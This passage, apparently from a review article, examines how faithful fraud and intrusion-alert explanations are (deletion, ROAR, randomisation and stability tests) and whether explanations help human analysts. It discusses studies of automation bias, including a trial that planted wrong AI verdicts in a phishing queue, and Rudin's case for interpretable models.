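All these measures require the model to score altered cases, some of which could never occur. For example, deleting the incoming payments from the furniture importer's record leaves an account that sends £47,000 abroad with no recent income to cover it. The score for that record may partly reflect how the model treats records unlike any in its training data, and an explanation can pass or fail for that reason.

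The replacement value may also have its own meaning. In the TalTech network alerts, for example, 0 and −1 are special codes in some fields. A tester who tries to remove such a feature by setting it to its lowest value instead gives the model different information about the alert.

One remedy is to take replacement values from real records that otherwise resemble the case, and to replace dependent fields together. But the tester can then measure only the joint effect of signals that always appear together.

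Hooker and colleagues proposed another test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in 2019. The tester removes the highest-ranked features from every training and test case, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on incomplete records, they no longer cause strange scores. The tester then compares the fall in accuracy with the fall from removing the same number of randomly chosen features.

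However, ROAR tests a different model from the one that raised the alert. The model in the earlier example relies only on the payee, but the device always changes with the payee. If the payee is removed, a retrained model can learn the same thing from the device, and accuracy doesn't fall. The explanation that correctly named the payee then looks worthless. ROAR also gives a result for a whole dataset, so it is better suited to choosing between explanation methods than to checking the explanation of one alert. Shanklin and colleagues leave it outside their framework because it changes the model as well as the input.

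### Randomisation and stability

A randomisation check tests whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. In the version Adebayo and colleagues described in 2018, the tester replaces a neural network's learned parameters with random numbers and computes the explanations again. If the explanations hardly change, they weren't describing what the network had learned. Another version, which also works for decision trees, shuffles the labels "fraud" and "legitimate" among the training cases and trains a new model. If the software still ranks the new payee first on most alerts, its explanations may be describing the payments instead of the model.

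A bank could adapt this check for a language model that turns breakdowns into prose. It would swap the breakdowns of two alerts and see whether the prose changes to match. If both explanations still describe a stolen login, the language model is probably relying on its general knowledge of fraud.

Passing a randomisation check is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A breakdown with every plus and minus sign reversed could also pass, because it would still change when the model changed.

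Stability tests check whether similar cases get similar explanations. Maximum sensitivity, for example, is the largest change in the explanation among cases close to the original. A stable explanation can still be unfaithful, since using the same sentence for every alert would be perfectly stable. Faithful explanations can also be unstable where the model's behaviour changes abruptly. If a model treats payments above £2,000 differently, payments of £1,990 and £2,010 should have different explanations. Testers can reduce this second problem by comparing only cases with nearly the same score, although two payments can get the same score for different reasons.

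Measures of faithfulness can be unreliable. Shanklin and colleagues cite work by Tomsett and colleagues, who used reliability tests from psychology and found that several measures for image explanations did not capture the same property. According to *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that widely used measures can be about 30% away from their expected values. A team can check a measure by running it on a simple points system, where the team knows how many points each input adds to the score.

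### Four explanation methods on network alerts

*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, by Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, applied several of these measures to real security alerts. TalTech's intrusion detection software produced the alerts over 60 days in early 2022, and people labelled groups of them as important or irrelevant. The researchers took 10,000 groups of each kind, trained a neural network on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. It misclassified 15 of the 4,000 test groups.

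They then explained 2,000 test cases with four methods. To calculate faithfulness correlation, they replaced random subsets of features with baseline values and checked whether the score fell most when the replaced features had the largest total share. A correlation of 1 is perfect. An explanation is monotonic if features with larger shares also have larger effects on the output.

| Method | Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | Monotonicity (high is good) | Maximum sensitivity (low is good) |
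|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78% | 0.0008 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 60% | 0.36 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64% | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 74% | 0.18 |

DeepLIFT came first on all three measures, which makes it the obvious candidate for this model. The two measures of faithfulness conflict on the methods below it. LIME is second on correlation and last on monotonicity, and the reverse is true of Integrated Gradients. A team choosing between these two would have to decide what it wanted its analysts to learn from the explanation, as in the credit case.

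Faithfulness also varied widely between alerts. DeepLIFT's correlation averaged 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so its explanations of some alerts were much less faithful than its average. Integrated Gradients had a standard deviation of 0.38, more than twice its average correlation.

Part of DeepLIFT's lead may come from the baseline. DeepLIFT compares each case with a single baseline, while the tested version of SHAP builds on DeepLIFT but averages over a set of background cases. DeepLIFT has an advantage if the test replaces features with values from that single baseline, but the paper doesn't specify the baseline values. This can't be the whole explanation, because Integrated Gradients also uses a single baseline and had the lowest correlation.

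The network's certainty may also affect the correlation. The network gave the paper's example alert a probability of 100%, and replacing a few features may hardly change such a score. The correlation would then depend on tiny changes. The differences between methods are statistically significant, but they come from one network trained on equal numbers of important and irrelevant alerts. An ordinary queue contains far more irrelevant alerts, and the methods could rank differently on another model.

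### Matching known laundering patterns

In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with laundering schemes whose members they knew. They used a synthetic dataset from IBM with about 5.1 million transactions over 18 days, 0.10% of them laundering. For many of the laundering transactions, the dataset includes the pattern they belong to, such as fan-in, where many accounts pay into one. The researchers trained three graph neural networks on earlier transactions and tested them on later ones.

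For each sampled laundering transaction, GNNExplainer ranked the surrounding payments by importance. The researchers compared the rest of the laundering ring with an equal number of top-ranked payments. They calculated the overlap as the number of payments in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For example, two lists of ten payments with four in common have an overlap of 4/16, or 25%. The researchers counted only the part of the ring within the neural network's reach, because a network with three layers can use payments at most three links away.

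For the best network, the average overlap was 21.4% for GNNExplainer, 10.5% for attention weights and 1.0% for a random choice of payments. Attention weights are the numbers the network uses to combine information from neighbouring payments.

| Pattern | GNNExplainer | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.0% | 38.6% |
| Fan-in | 34.8% | 11.6% |
| Scatter-gather | 19.7% | 1.2% |
| Cycle | 18.3% | 1.9% |
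| Fan-out | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| Gather-scatter | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Stack | 4.1% | 2.1% |

These results come from only five transactions per pattern, 35 in all. The lead over the random choice is far too large to be luck, but the results for individual patterns are rough. On average, only about 31% of the payments GNNExplainer listed belonged to the ring, so an investigator following the list would have spent most of their time on other payments. For the stack pattern, only 24% of the ring was within the network's reach on average.

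Shahbazi and colleagues call this overlap "faithfulness", but it compares the explanation with the simulated laundering ring, not with the model. If the model flagged a payment because of its format and currency, without using the other payments in the ring, a faithful explanation of that alert would have an overlap of zero. A program that copied the ring from the dataset's annotations would score 100% without running the model.

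GNNExplainer's average overlap was about 11.5% for the smallest network, 14% for a larger version of it and 21.4% for the best one. Shahbazi and colleagues conclude that the best network had the most faithful explanations. But the weaker networks may have used the rings less, which would also explain why they detected laundering less well. If so, faithful explanations of those networks should have a low overlap.

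GNNExplainer searches for links that preserve the network's output, which is some reason to think its lists were at least partly faithful. A deletion test like the one Dhanuka and Rastogi ran on intrusion alerts would be better evidence. The tester would delete the listed payments, run the network again, and compare the result with that of deleting the same number of unlisted payments.

That test would also make the overlap easier to interpret. If the score falls sharply when the tester deletes the listed payments that belong to the ring, but not when the tester deletes the other listed payments, then GNNExplainer listed the others incorrectly, and the developers would need to fix the explanation method. If deleting the others also lowers the score, the list was faithful, but the network relies on payments unrelated to the scheme, and the developers would need to fix the network.

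### How often do fraud studies test their explanations?

*Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* states that over 80% of papers on explainable fraud detection use predictive performance in place of explanation quality, and credits the figure to Zafar and Wu. The source appears to be *Methodological Challenges in Explainable AI for Fraud Detection*, a preprint that reviews 49 peer-reviewed articles and also calls the problem an "evaluation vacuum". The original figure therefore means at least 40 of the 49 articles selected for one review, but the later paper extends it to the whole field.

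Even if the finding applies only to those 40 articles, it describes a basic error. Predictive performance depends only on the model's scores and the true outcomes. If a bank shuffled the explanations among its alerts, its detection rate and precision would stay the same.

The paper that repeats the figure does test its explanations, on 590,540 online payments. It removes some of the model's features and measures how well the model can still tell fraudulent payments from legitimate ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, normally scored 0.87. Removing the five features ranked highest by SHAP lowered the score by 0.19, and removing the top 15 lowered it by 0.29. With only the top five features, the model scored 0.50, and with only the top 15, it scored 0.51. The top features mattered, but they weren't enough for the model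 to detect fraud.

The paper criticises the neural network's explanations because the network's result with five features, 0.49, was close to chance, but XGBoost's result of 0.50 was just as close. Another of the neural network's figures is slightly negative, which is impossible for this measure and suggests an error. The test itself may also have caused the poor results for both models, because a record with five real values and more than 400 blanked ones is unlike any payment in their training data.

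The paper nevertheless recommends the XGBoost explanations for regulatory documents, mainly because they ranked features almost identically across 30 samples of 200 payments. That ranking describes the model's behaviour over many payments, so it gives a bank some assurance about its documentation but doesn't show that the explanation of any particular alert is faithful.

### A test sequence for a bank or security team

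A team could run these tests before showing explanations to reviewers. Finding out whether the explanations help reviewers requires separate experiments with people.

1. Write out what each line of the explanation implies about the score, including the comparison behind it. "New payee +0.40" might become "compared with a usual payment to a known payee, the new payee accounts for 0.40 of the score".

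2. Collect a few hundred alerts from different periods, customer groups and score ranges, including some that turned out to be false. Save the exact inputs, the model version and the threshold. With 200 alerts, a pass rate of 90% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

3. Try the chosen measures on a simple model with a known breakdown. Reject any measure that doesn't rank the correct breakdown above one with its values shuffled.

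4. Replace the named signals with values from similar real cases, keeping dependent fields together, and record comprehensiveness and sufficiency for each alert. Then replace the same number of unnamed signals. If the first change cancels 85% of the alerts and the second cancels 80%, the explanation has done little to identify what mattered.

5. Train a copy of the model on shuffled labels and check that the explanations change.

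6. Explain each alert several times, then explain slightly altered versions with nearly the same score. Record how often the leading signal changes.

7. For written accounts, exchange the breakdowns of pairs of alerts and check that the prose changes to match. If a language model makes the decision itself, test its stated reasons with an added cue instead.

8. Set the pass marks before looking at the results, and examine failures separately for each type of alert. Where explanations fail, show reviewers the underlying records without weights or reasons. Repeat the tests after any change to the model, the baseline, the display phrases or the language model's instructions.

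## Do explanations help reviewers, or lead them to accept wrong alerts?

Testing whether an explanation helps reviewers requires comparing people who see it with people who see the same alert without it, and checking both groups' decisions against the true outcomes. Very few studies have done this with professionals. The two best-known studies used the same three fraud analysts and reached different conclusions.

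### Three fraud analysts and 1,300 purchases

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with an online retailer that uses a type of random forest to score each purchase for fraud. Analysts review the purchases with inconclusive scores. Three professional analysts first judged 200 purchases from the transaction details alone, then 200 with the model's score added, and finally 900 with an explanation as well.

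LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter (a program that uses the Saabas method) each explained 300 of those 900 purchases. Every explanation listed six features in the same format, with red for features that raised the score and green for those that lowered it. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, so random guessing would have given an accuracy of 50%.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine purchases declined | Seconds per decision |
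|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

Seeing the model's score made the analysts faster, but their accuracy fell to barely above chance. Adding explanations restored much of the lost accuracy, though no explanation method brought it back to the 62% they had reached without the model. The gain over the score alone was between 5 and 9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant even at the study's 10% significance level.

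The methods did not differ significantly in accuracy either. Analysts decided fastest with TreeInterpreter and were least likely to agree that LIME's explanations sped them up. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one of them appeared in about 90% of its explanations, so citing it did little to distinguish one purchase from another.

### The replication

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same retailer and analysts, but made it more like the analysts' normal work. They used the actual fraud rate among reviewed purchases, 15%, and let analysts escalate a purchase to a senior colleague. The analysts judged 500 purchases in each of seven conditions. Two conditions used fake explanations, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as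 the seconds in the time of purchase.

They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue. In consultation with the analysts, they estimated that a missed fraud costs the retailer three times the value of the purchase, because it also brings card fees and attracts more fraud. Declining a genuine purchase costs 0.8 times its value, because the retailer may lose the sale and occasionally the customer. An approved genuine purchase is worth four times its value, counting what the customer will buy later. This gives

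percent dollar regret = (3 × value of missed frauds + 0.8 × value of declined genuine purchases) / (4 × value of all genuine purchases)

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 purchases of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent, and misses eight frauds and declines ten genuine purchases. The missed frauds cost $2,400 and the declined purchases cost $800, out of a possible $34,000, so the regret is 9.4%. The study counted escalated purchases as correct but added ten minutes to the decision time for each.

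| What the analysts saw | Regret (low is good) | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine purchases declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 65.6 |
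| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62.2 |

The score helped the analysts this time. They decided 28 seconds faster on average, mostly because they escalated fewer purchases, and their accuracy rose. The explanations did not significantly improve regret, accuracy or any other measure of correctness, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per decision.

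The choice of measure matters because LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret. Analysts using LIME declined few genuine purchases but missed more than 60% of the frauds. Approving every purchase would have been 85% accurate, better than any condition in the table, but the regret would have been about 13% if all purchases had the same value. The ranking depends on the estimated costs. If a missed fraud cost no more than a declined genuine purchase, LIME would probably have done slightly better than the score alone.

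### Why the conclusion changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues (2024) present their result as drastically different from that of the 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues. Part of the difference may be in how they describe the earlier study. They write that it found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported no significant difference between any explanation method and the score alone. The gain in the 2021 study may have been due to chance, and the 2024 study did not find it again.

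The new fraud rate and the new measure can't explain the change by arithmetic alone. If the analysts had made errors at their 2021 rates in a queue with 15% fraud and purchases of equal value, their regret would have been about 13.8% with the score alone and between 11.5% and 12.4% with explanations, so the explanations would still have looked useful.

The analysts' results with only the score changed most. In 2021 they caught 25% of the frauds and declined 20% of the genuine purchases. In the replication they caught 49% and declined 12%, so there was little lost accuracy for the explanations to recover.

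The fraud rate could still have mattered by changing how the analysts interpreted the score. In the queue they usually reviewed, about one purchase in seven was fraudulent. In the 2021 sample, half were, so the same score meant a much higher risk, and an analyst who interpreted it as usual would have approved too many frauds. Amarasinghe and colleagues also suggest that the analysts' expectations about the fraud rate affected their decisions. But they changed the fraud rate, the sample and the available choices together, so we can't tell from the two studies which change was responsible.

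Both studies also showed the conditions in a fixed order, starting with the transaction details alone, so practice and fatigue could have affected the comparisons. The results may not apply to other teams because only three analysts took part, although they were the retailer's entire available staff.

The replication was too small to rule out an effect of explanations. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the share caught has a standard error of roughly 6 percentage points. The drop from 49% with the score alone to about 39% with explanations could be due to chance or to real harm from the explanations.

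### What fake explanations can show

An explanation might improve reviewers' decisions because of its content, or because seeing any list of reasons makes them slow down and think. A condition that shows random features helps separate these two causes. If real and random explanations had improved decisions equally, the improvement would have come from seeing a list of reasons, whatever its content. In the replication, neither kind improved decisions, so there was no improvement to attribute to either cause.

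The similar results suggest that the content of the real explanations made little difference to decisions. They don't show whether that content was faithful, because the TreeSHAP explanations may have described the model accurately and still been of no use to the analysts.

The results also don't show that the analysts believed the fake explanations. They rated the quality of information much lower with random or irrelevant features than with real explanations, and were less confident in their decisions. One analyst said in an interview that he stopped using explanations that didn't make sense, and worked faster as a result. The analysts saw the fake explanations last, after three real methods, and may have learned by then to ignore explanations. Mixing real and fake explanations in random order would give a fairer comparison.

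The analysts' ratings also conflict with their performance. Analysts said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME, which had the worst regret. They rated the available information as high quality 54% of the time with the score alone and 68% with LIME. A bank that chose a display based on its analysts' preferences might therefore have chosen LIME.

### Simulated reviewers

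Because professional analysts are scarce, some researchers first test explanations on a machine-learning model that stands in for the reviewer. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), Martin, Chen and colleagues did this with the data from the replication. They trained a random forest to predict fraud from the information an analyst would see: the transaction, the score and the six features in the explanation. Each simulated reviewer learned from 1,000 purchases and judged another 500.

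| Explanation | Regret, simulated reviewer | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 4.7% to 12.7% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 6.1% to 13.1% |
| TreeSHAP | 8.1% | 5.2% to 10.5% |
| TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 5.4% to 8.7% |

The intervals overlap, so none of the explanations clearly beat having no explanation. This agrees with the human result but supports it only modestly, because the simulation used the same purchases as the experiment and its intervals are too wide to rule out a useful improvement. The simulated reviewers were also no better than the fraud model's own score at predicting which purchases the real analysts declined.

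A simulation like this measures whether an explanation contains information that helps predict fraud. Martin and colleagues say it does not imitate how a person decides. A random forest isn't affected by time pressure or a confident tone, so the simulation can't reveal over-reliance. It is better suited to rejecting unpromising explanations before analysts spend time on them.

Simulating reviewers can also suggest new designs. When the simulated reviewers saw only the score and the six features from TreeInterpreter, without the other details of the purchase, their regret was 7.2%, almost the same as with those details. With LIME, regret rose from 10.3% to 15.2%. A much shorter screen might therefore save analysts time with some methods, though nobody had tested that on the analysts.

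### Why people accept wrong outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of weighing other evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about language models that check software for vulnerabilities, summarises the research on this bias in people. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the aid did not point it out. An analyst makes an error of commission by freezing an innocent customer's account because of an alert, and an error of omission by passing a fraudulent payment because its score was low.

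The opposite problem is disuse, which means ignoring an aid when it is right. Frequent false alarms often cause it. In many queues most alerts are false, so reviewers may learn to dismiss them all. A high rating doesn't always persuade people. Reviewers quickly cancelled the Kenwood High School alert despite its alleged 90% rating.

An explanation can increase over-reliance if the reader takes it as a sign of competence. People who give detailed reasons usually know the subject, but software can produce equally detailed reasons for a wrong output. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites experiments in which long written explanations supporting an AI's prediction caused over-reliance, because people believed plausible text without checking its accuracy or logic. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* reports Cedro and Martens' finding that over 90% of non-experts considered written accounts of SHAP values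 convincing. This would be worrying if they found accounts of wrong predictions just as convincing.

Someone can also be convinced by an explanation without understanding the model. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether a written account made it easier to predict if a forecasting model's output would be higher, lower or similar after its three most influential inputs changed. Accuracy was 53% with SHAP values alone and 58% with a written account added, a difference that could easily be chance. Always answering "higher" would have scored 47%.

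Reviewers also weigh how much work it takes to check an explanation. An analyst can confirm in one click that the customer added the recipient seven minutes before the payment. If the explanation is that the customer's behaviour "resembles account takeover", the analyst has to reconstruct the whole case to check it, and may accept it unchecked. *From Text to Trust* (2025) notes that people under time pressure may follow an AI blindly, which makes them faster but less accurate.

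The effort of checking an explanation helps to explain why experiments on over-reliance disagree. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) is often cited for the more hopeful view. *Trusting the Tool* summarises the research as showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easier than solving the task alone. A list of weights rarely makes a fraud alert that easy to check. The analyst can verify that the phone is new, but that doesn't settle whether the payment is fraud.

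Another experiment, which *From Text to Trust* cites, reduced over-reliance by highlighting only the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own reasoning. For alerts, this could leave out signals the analyst had overlooked. If the model flagged a payment because of the receiving account and the analyst was thinking about the phone, the display would emphasise the phone and omit the account.

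### Planted errors in a phishing queue

The clearest measurement of over-reliance among security professionals comes from a trial of a Microsoft product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 external analysts to three groups. Each analyst classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without help. A second saw an AI agent's verdicts and could open a short written justification for each. A third received emails sorted by the agent's verdicts but did not know they had been sorted that way.

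The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the study, so Bono added some. He reversed its verdicts on two emails in each analyst's queue, one harmless and one malicious. He gave each malicious email with a reversed verdict a believable justification, taken from the agent's explanation of a similar harmless email. The analysts who saw verdicts learned that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

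| Agent's verdict | Wrong decisions, analysts without help | Wrong decisions, analysts who saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 18% | 12% |
| "Malicious", planted error | 48% | 54% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 35% | 14% |
| "Not malicious", planted error | 17% | 46% |

Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict were 29 percentage points more likely to miss the attack. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so it is strong evidence of over-reliance.

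On false alerts, analysts with the agent made errors 6 percentage points more often than the unaided group, a difference that was not significant. Bono concludes that the analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them. This is supported by the 53% more time they spent on malicious emails than the unaided group. But each analyst saw only one planted false alert, so the data are compatible with anything from a 13-point reduction in errors to a 25-point increase. More than half of the analysts who saw a false alert from the agent accepted it, though nearly as large a share of the unaided analysts misjudged the same kind of email.

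Following the agent was still sensible on average. For the 20 emails that the agent called harmless, analysts who saw its verdicts raised about four fewer false alarms each and missed about 0.3 more attacks. This was a net benefit unless a missed attack was more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm, and the experiment's scoring treated it as four times as bad. An analyst who follows a system that is right 95% of the time can be acting reasonably and still miss most of its errors.

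Bono recommends that analysts skip the emails the agent calls harmless, because they mostly agree with the agent anyway. In his calculation, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and about 83% of that gain came from removing the emails the agent called harmless from the queue. But analysts who saw false "not malicious" verdicts still caught 54% of the planted attacks, and they would catch none if those emails were removed.

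The trial can't separate the effect of the justifications from that of the verdicts because no group saw verdicts alone. The justification was in a separate file, and some analysts may never have opened it. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a hospital study for the same gap. That study compared five anaesthetists' judgements with and without a complete system of predictions and SHAP explanations, so it couldn't show whether the explanations had contributed. Bono works for the company that sells the agent, so there is reason to want an independent replication.

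### Which style of explanation suits security analysts?

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) compared four styles of explanation in a study of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each person sorted 16 simulated alerts, four with each style, into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives.

The confidence display showed probability bars. The written rationale gave an observation, some reasoning and a conclusion in two or three sentences. The counterfactual display showed what would have lowered the alert's priority, sometimes with sliders for testing other values. The hybrid display showed a confidence bar, with the written rationale available on request.

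| Style | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload (0 to 100) | Trust (0 to 100) | Changed first decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

Accuracy was significantly higher with the hybrid and counterfactual displays than with the other two, and did not differ significantly between the hybrid and the counterfactual. People found the counterfactual display the most demanding. They read the written rationales quickly, and Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. One participant said that counterfactuals tested whether the AI's logic matched their own.

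This is a useful pilot study, but it can't show that explanations help. Nobody judged alerts without an explanation, so even the best style might have been worse than no explanation. Each percentage is based on 96 decisions by 24 people, half of them students. The paper describes rotating the order of the styles but not how alerts were assigned to styles, so one style might have had easier alerts.

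Rajhans's trust scores come from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation. A score of 77.9 means more trust than 54.2, whether or not the trust was justified. Rajhans calls this "trust calibration", but measuring calibration would require counting how often people followed the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, and the paper doesn't report those figures. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends treating the results as preliminary because the sample was small.

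### An AI companion in a working security team

Field studies show what analysts do with real alerts, but they allow less experimental control. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, spent 14 months in the security operations centre of a large university. They built an assistant that looks up the evidence for an alert and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Six experienced analysts, most of them probably students, used it on 108 alerts between late April and July 2026.

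At first the assistant reported its findings only as text, and the analysts were reluctant to accept them even when they were correct. They used the assistant on only three alerts in the first month. The researchers then added automatic screenshots of the pages the assistant had consulted, and the analysts used it on another 105 alerts. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those reports. Because the language model couldn't produce screenshots itself, the analysts could use them to check whether its text was true without repeating the search.

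The analysts reused some or all of the assistant's text on 91% of alerts but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. Of the 40 alerts it marked as uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same type of encrypted connection, which students at this university often set up for their own projects. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no way to look it up.

The assistant labelled seven alerts "malicious" that the analyst labelled "benign". One of these was a clear error by the assistant. The alert's documentation mentioned a known piece of malware as an example, and the assistant wrote as if it had found that malware on the machine. It also looked up the malware's page on a reputation service. A screenshot of that page would be genuine but unrelated to the machine. The analyst rejected the verdict.

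These disagreements show that the analysts did not accept all of the assistant's output, but they don't measure over-reliance. Nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts, so it is unknown how often the assistant and the analyst were both wrong. Analysts also chose which alerts to give to the assistant. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also cite a study by Singh and colleagues of 3,090 questions that 45 security analysts asked language models over ten months. Those analysts mostly used the models to interpret technical data and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves.

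### Do countermeasures work?

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some make people consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand how reliable the system is.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the score belongs to the first group, and it has the best experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduced over-reliance. In Bono's trial, unaided analysts missed only 17% of the planted attacks, which suggests that analysts who decided first would usually start from the right answer on an attack. But they also wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, and would have had to correct those decisions afterwards. *ContextBuddy* warns that delaying the advice can lead people to ignore it when it is right, especially experienced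 analysts who distrust AI. A bank could limit these drawbacks by requiring a first decision only on a random sample of alerts, or only where a mistake would do serious harm.

Showing reviewers the evidence against an alert is promising, but little research has tested it directly. ContextBuddy's dashboard shows such evidence for every type of event, without recommending a type. In a study with 13 people who were not security analysts, accuracy rose by 21% and the time per alert fell by 24% when the software also suggested which information to examine. The study tested those suggestions, so it doesn't show what the opposing evidence contributed. The idea is easy to try in fraud alerts, because a signal breakdown already contains the signals that lowered the score. The designer only has to reserve space for them, instead of listing the largest contributions regardless of direction.

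Evidence on showing uncertainty is mixed. Participants in Rajhans's study were least accurate with the confidence display, and 42% said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details. Bono's analysts knew the agent's average error rates, which were accurate for their queue, and still missed nearly half of the planted attacks. A reviewer can't use an average to identify which verdict is wrong. Naming the missing information may be more useful, for example "no record of whether this customer has paid this recipient from another account". The university's analysts did well with the assistant's uncertain verdicts when they knew the missing fact. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies examine how such signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate, especially when one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other.

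Adding known false alerts to the queue can measure over-reliance, but no study here tested whether it also reduces it. Bono's planted errors revealed a problem that overall accuracy would have hidden. A bank could do the same with closed cases by giving some false alerts a high score and a believable explanation. It should show the same cases to a second group of reviewers without the score or explanation, because some cases mislead people even without them. A third group would need to see only the score, to separate its effect from that of the explanation. With 100 decisions in each group, the difference in error rates between two groups would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

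Planted alerts might also improve decisions by giving quick feedback. The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that in normal work they learn from regular reviews of their mistakes, but the experiment had no such reviews. The outcome of a real alert can take weeks to emerge, while the answer to a planted one is available at once. The bank would have to ensure that no planted alert could freeze a real account, tell reviewers in advance that some alerts are tests, and keep planted alerts rare, since each one takes time away from a real case.

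## Would a model simple enough to read remove the problem?

None of these countermeasures makes an explanation more faithful. A bank could instead use a model whose calculation people can follow and show that calculation as the reasons for an alert, so it wouldn't need a separate explanation.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for using models simple enough to read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explaining black-box models instead of building interpretable ones is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation can't match the model in every case, because an explanation that did would make the original model unnecessary. Where the two differ, the explanation is wrong, and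 its reader can't tell which cases those are. She also rejects the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case and adds that the field developed around low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements. It questions whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box, and criticises most people who use machine learning for never trying to build an interpretable model. According to *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Awasthi similarly argues that SHAP explanations expose banks to compliance risks, because they can vary between runs and offer no guarantees about causes.

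Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong fits LIME best, since LIME builds a simpler copy of the model. A counterfactual doesn't copy the model, so a statement like "The score would have been 0.15 with a known payee" can be exactly true even if nobody can read the model. This answers Rudin's argument in principle, but in practice the reviewer still has to trust whoever ran the calculation.

A more serious reply is that a readable model may be less accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* says that in high-stakes decisions even one false positive could be too many, but a system that looks for rare events produces false positives at almost any useful threshold. If the readable model produces more of them, more innocent customers have their payments stopped, and a clear explanation does little to make up for that.

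Companies also worry that thieves will learn to avoid rules that anyone can read, but a bank can show a model to its analysts and auditors without publishing it. Readable rules are harder to write for camera images, because a rule needs inputs that mean something to a person, such as an amount or a date, and a single pixel doesn't. Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace black boxes, but the three designs below suit payments and customer records much better.

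### Rules, scorecards and additive models

An explicit rule might raise an alert if the customer added the recipient less than an hour ago and the amount is over three times her average. For the £4,800 payment, the system can display the rule and the two values that satisfied it. Together these give the complete reason for the alert and show what would have prevented it. But a rule doesn't show how strong the case is, and a payment just under the limit raises no alert. If the rules form an ordered list in which the first match decides, a full explanation must also say that no earlier rule applied.

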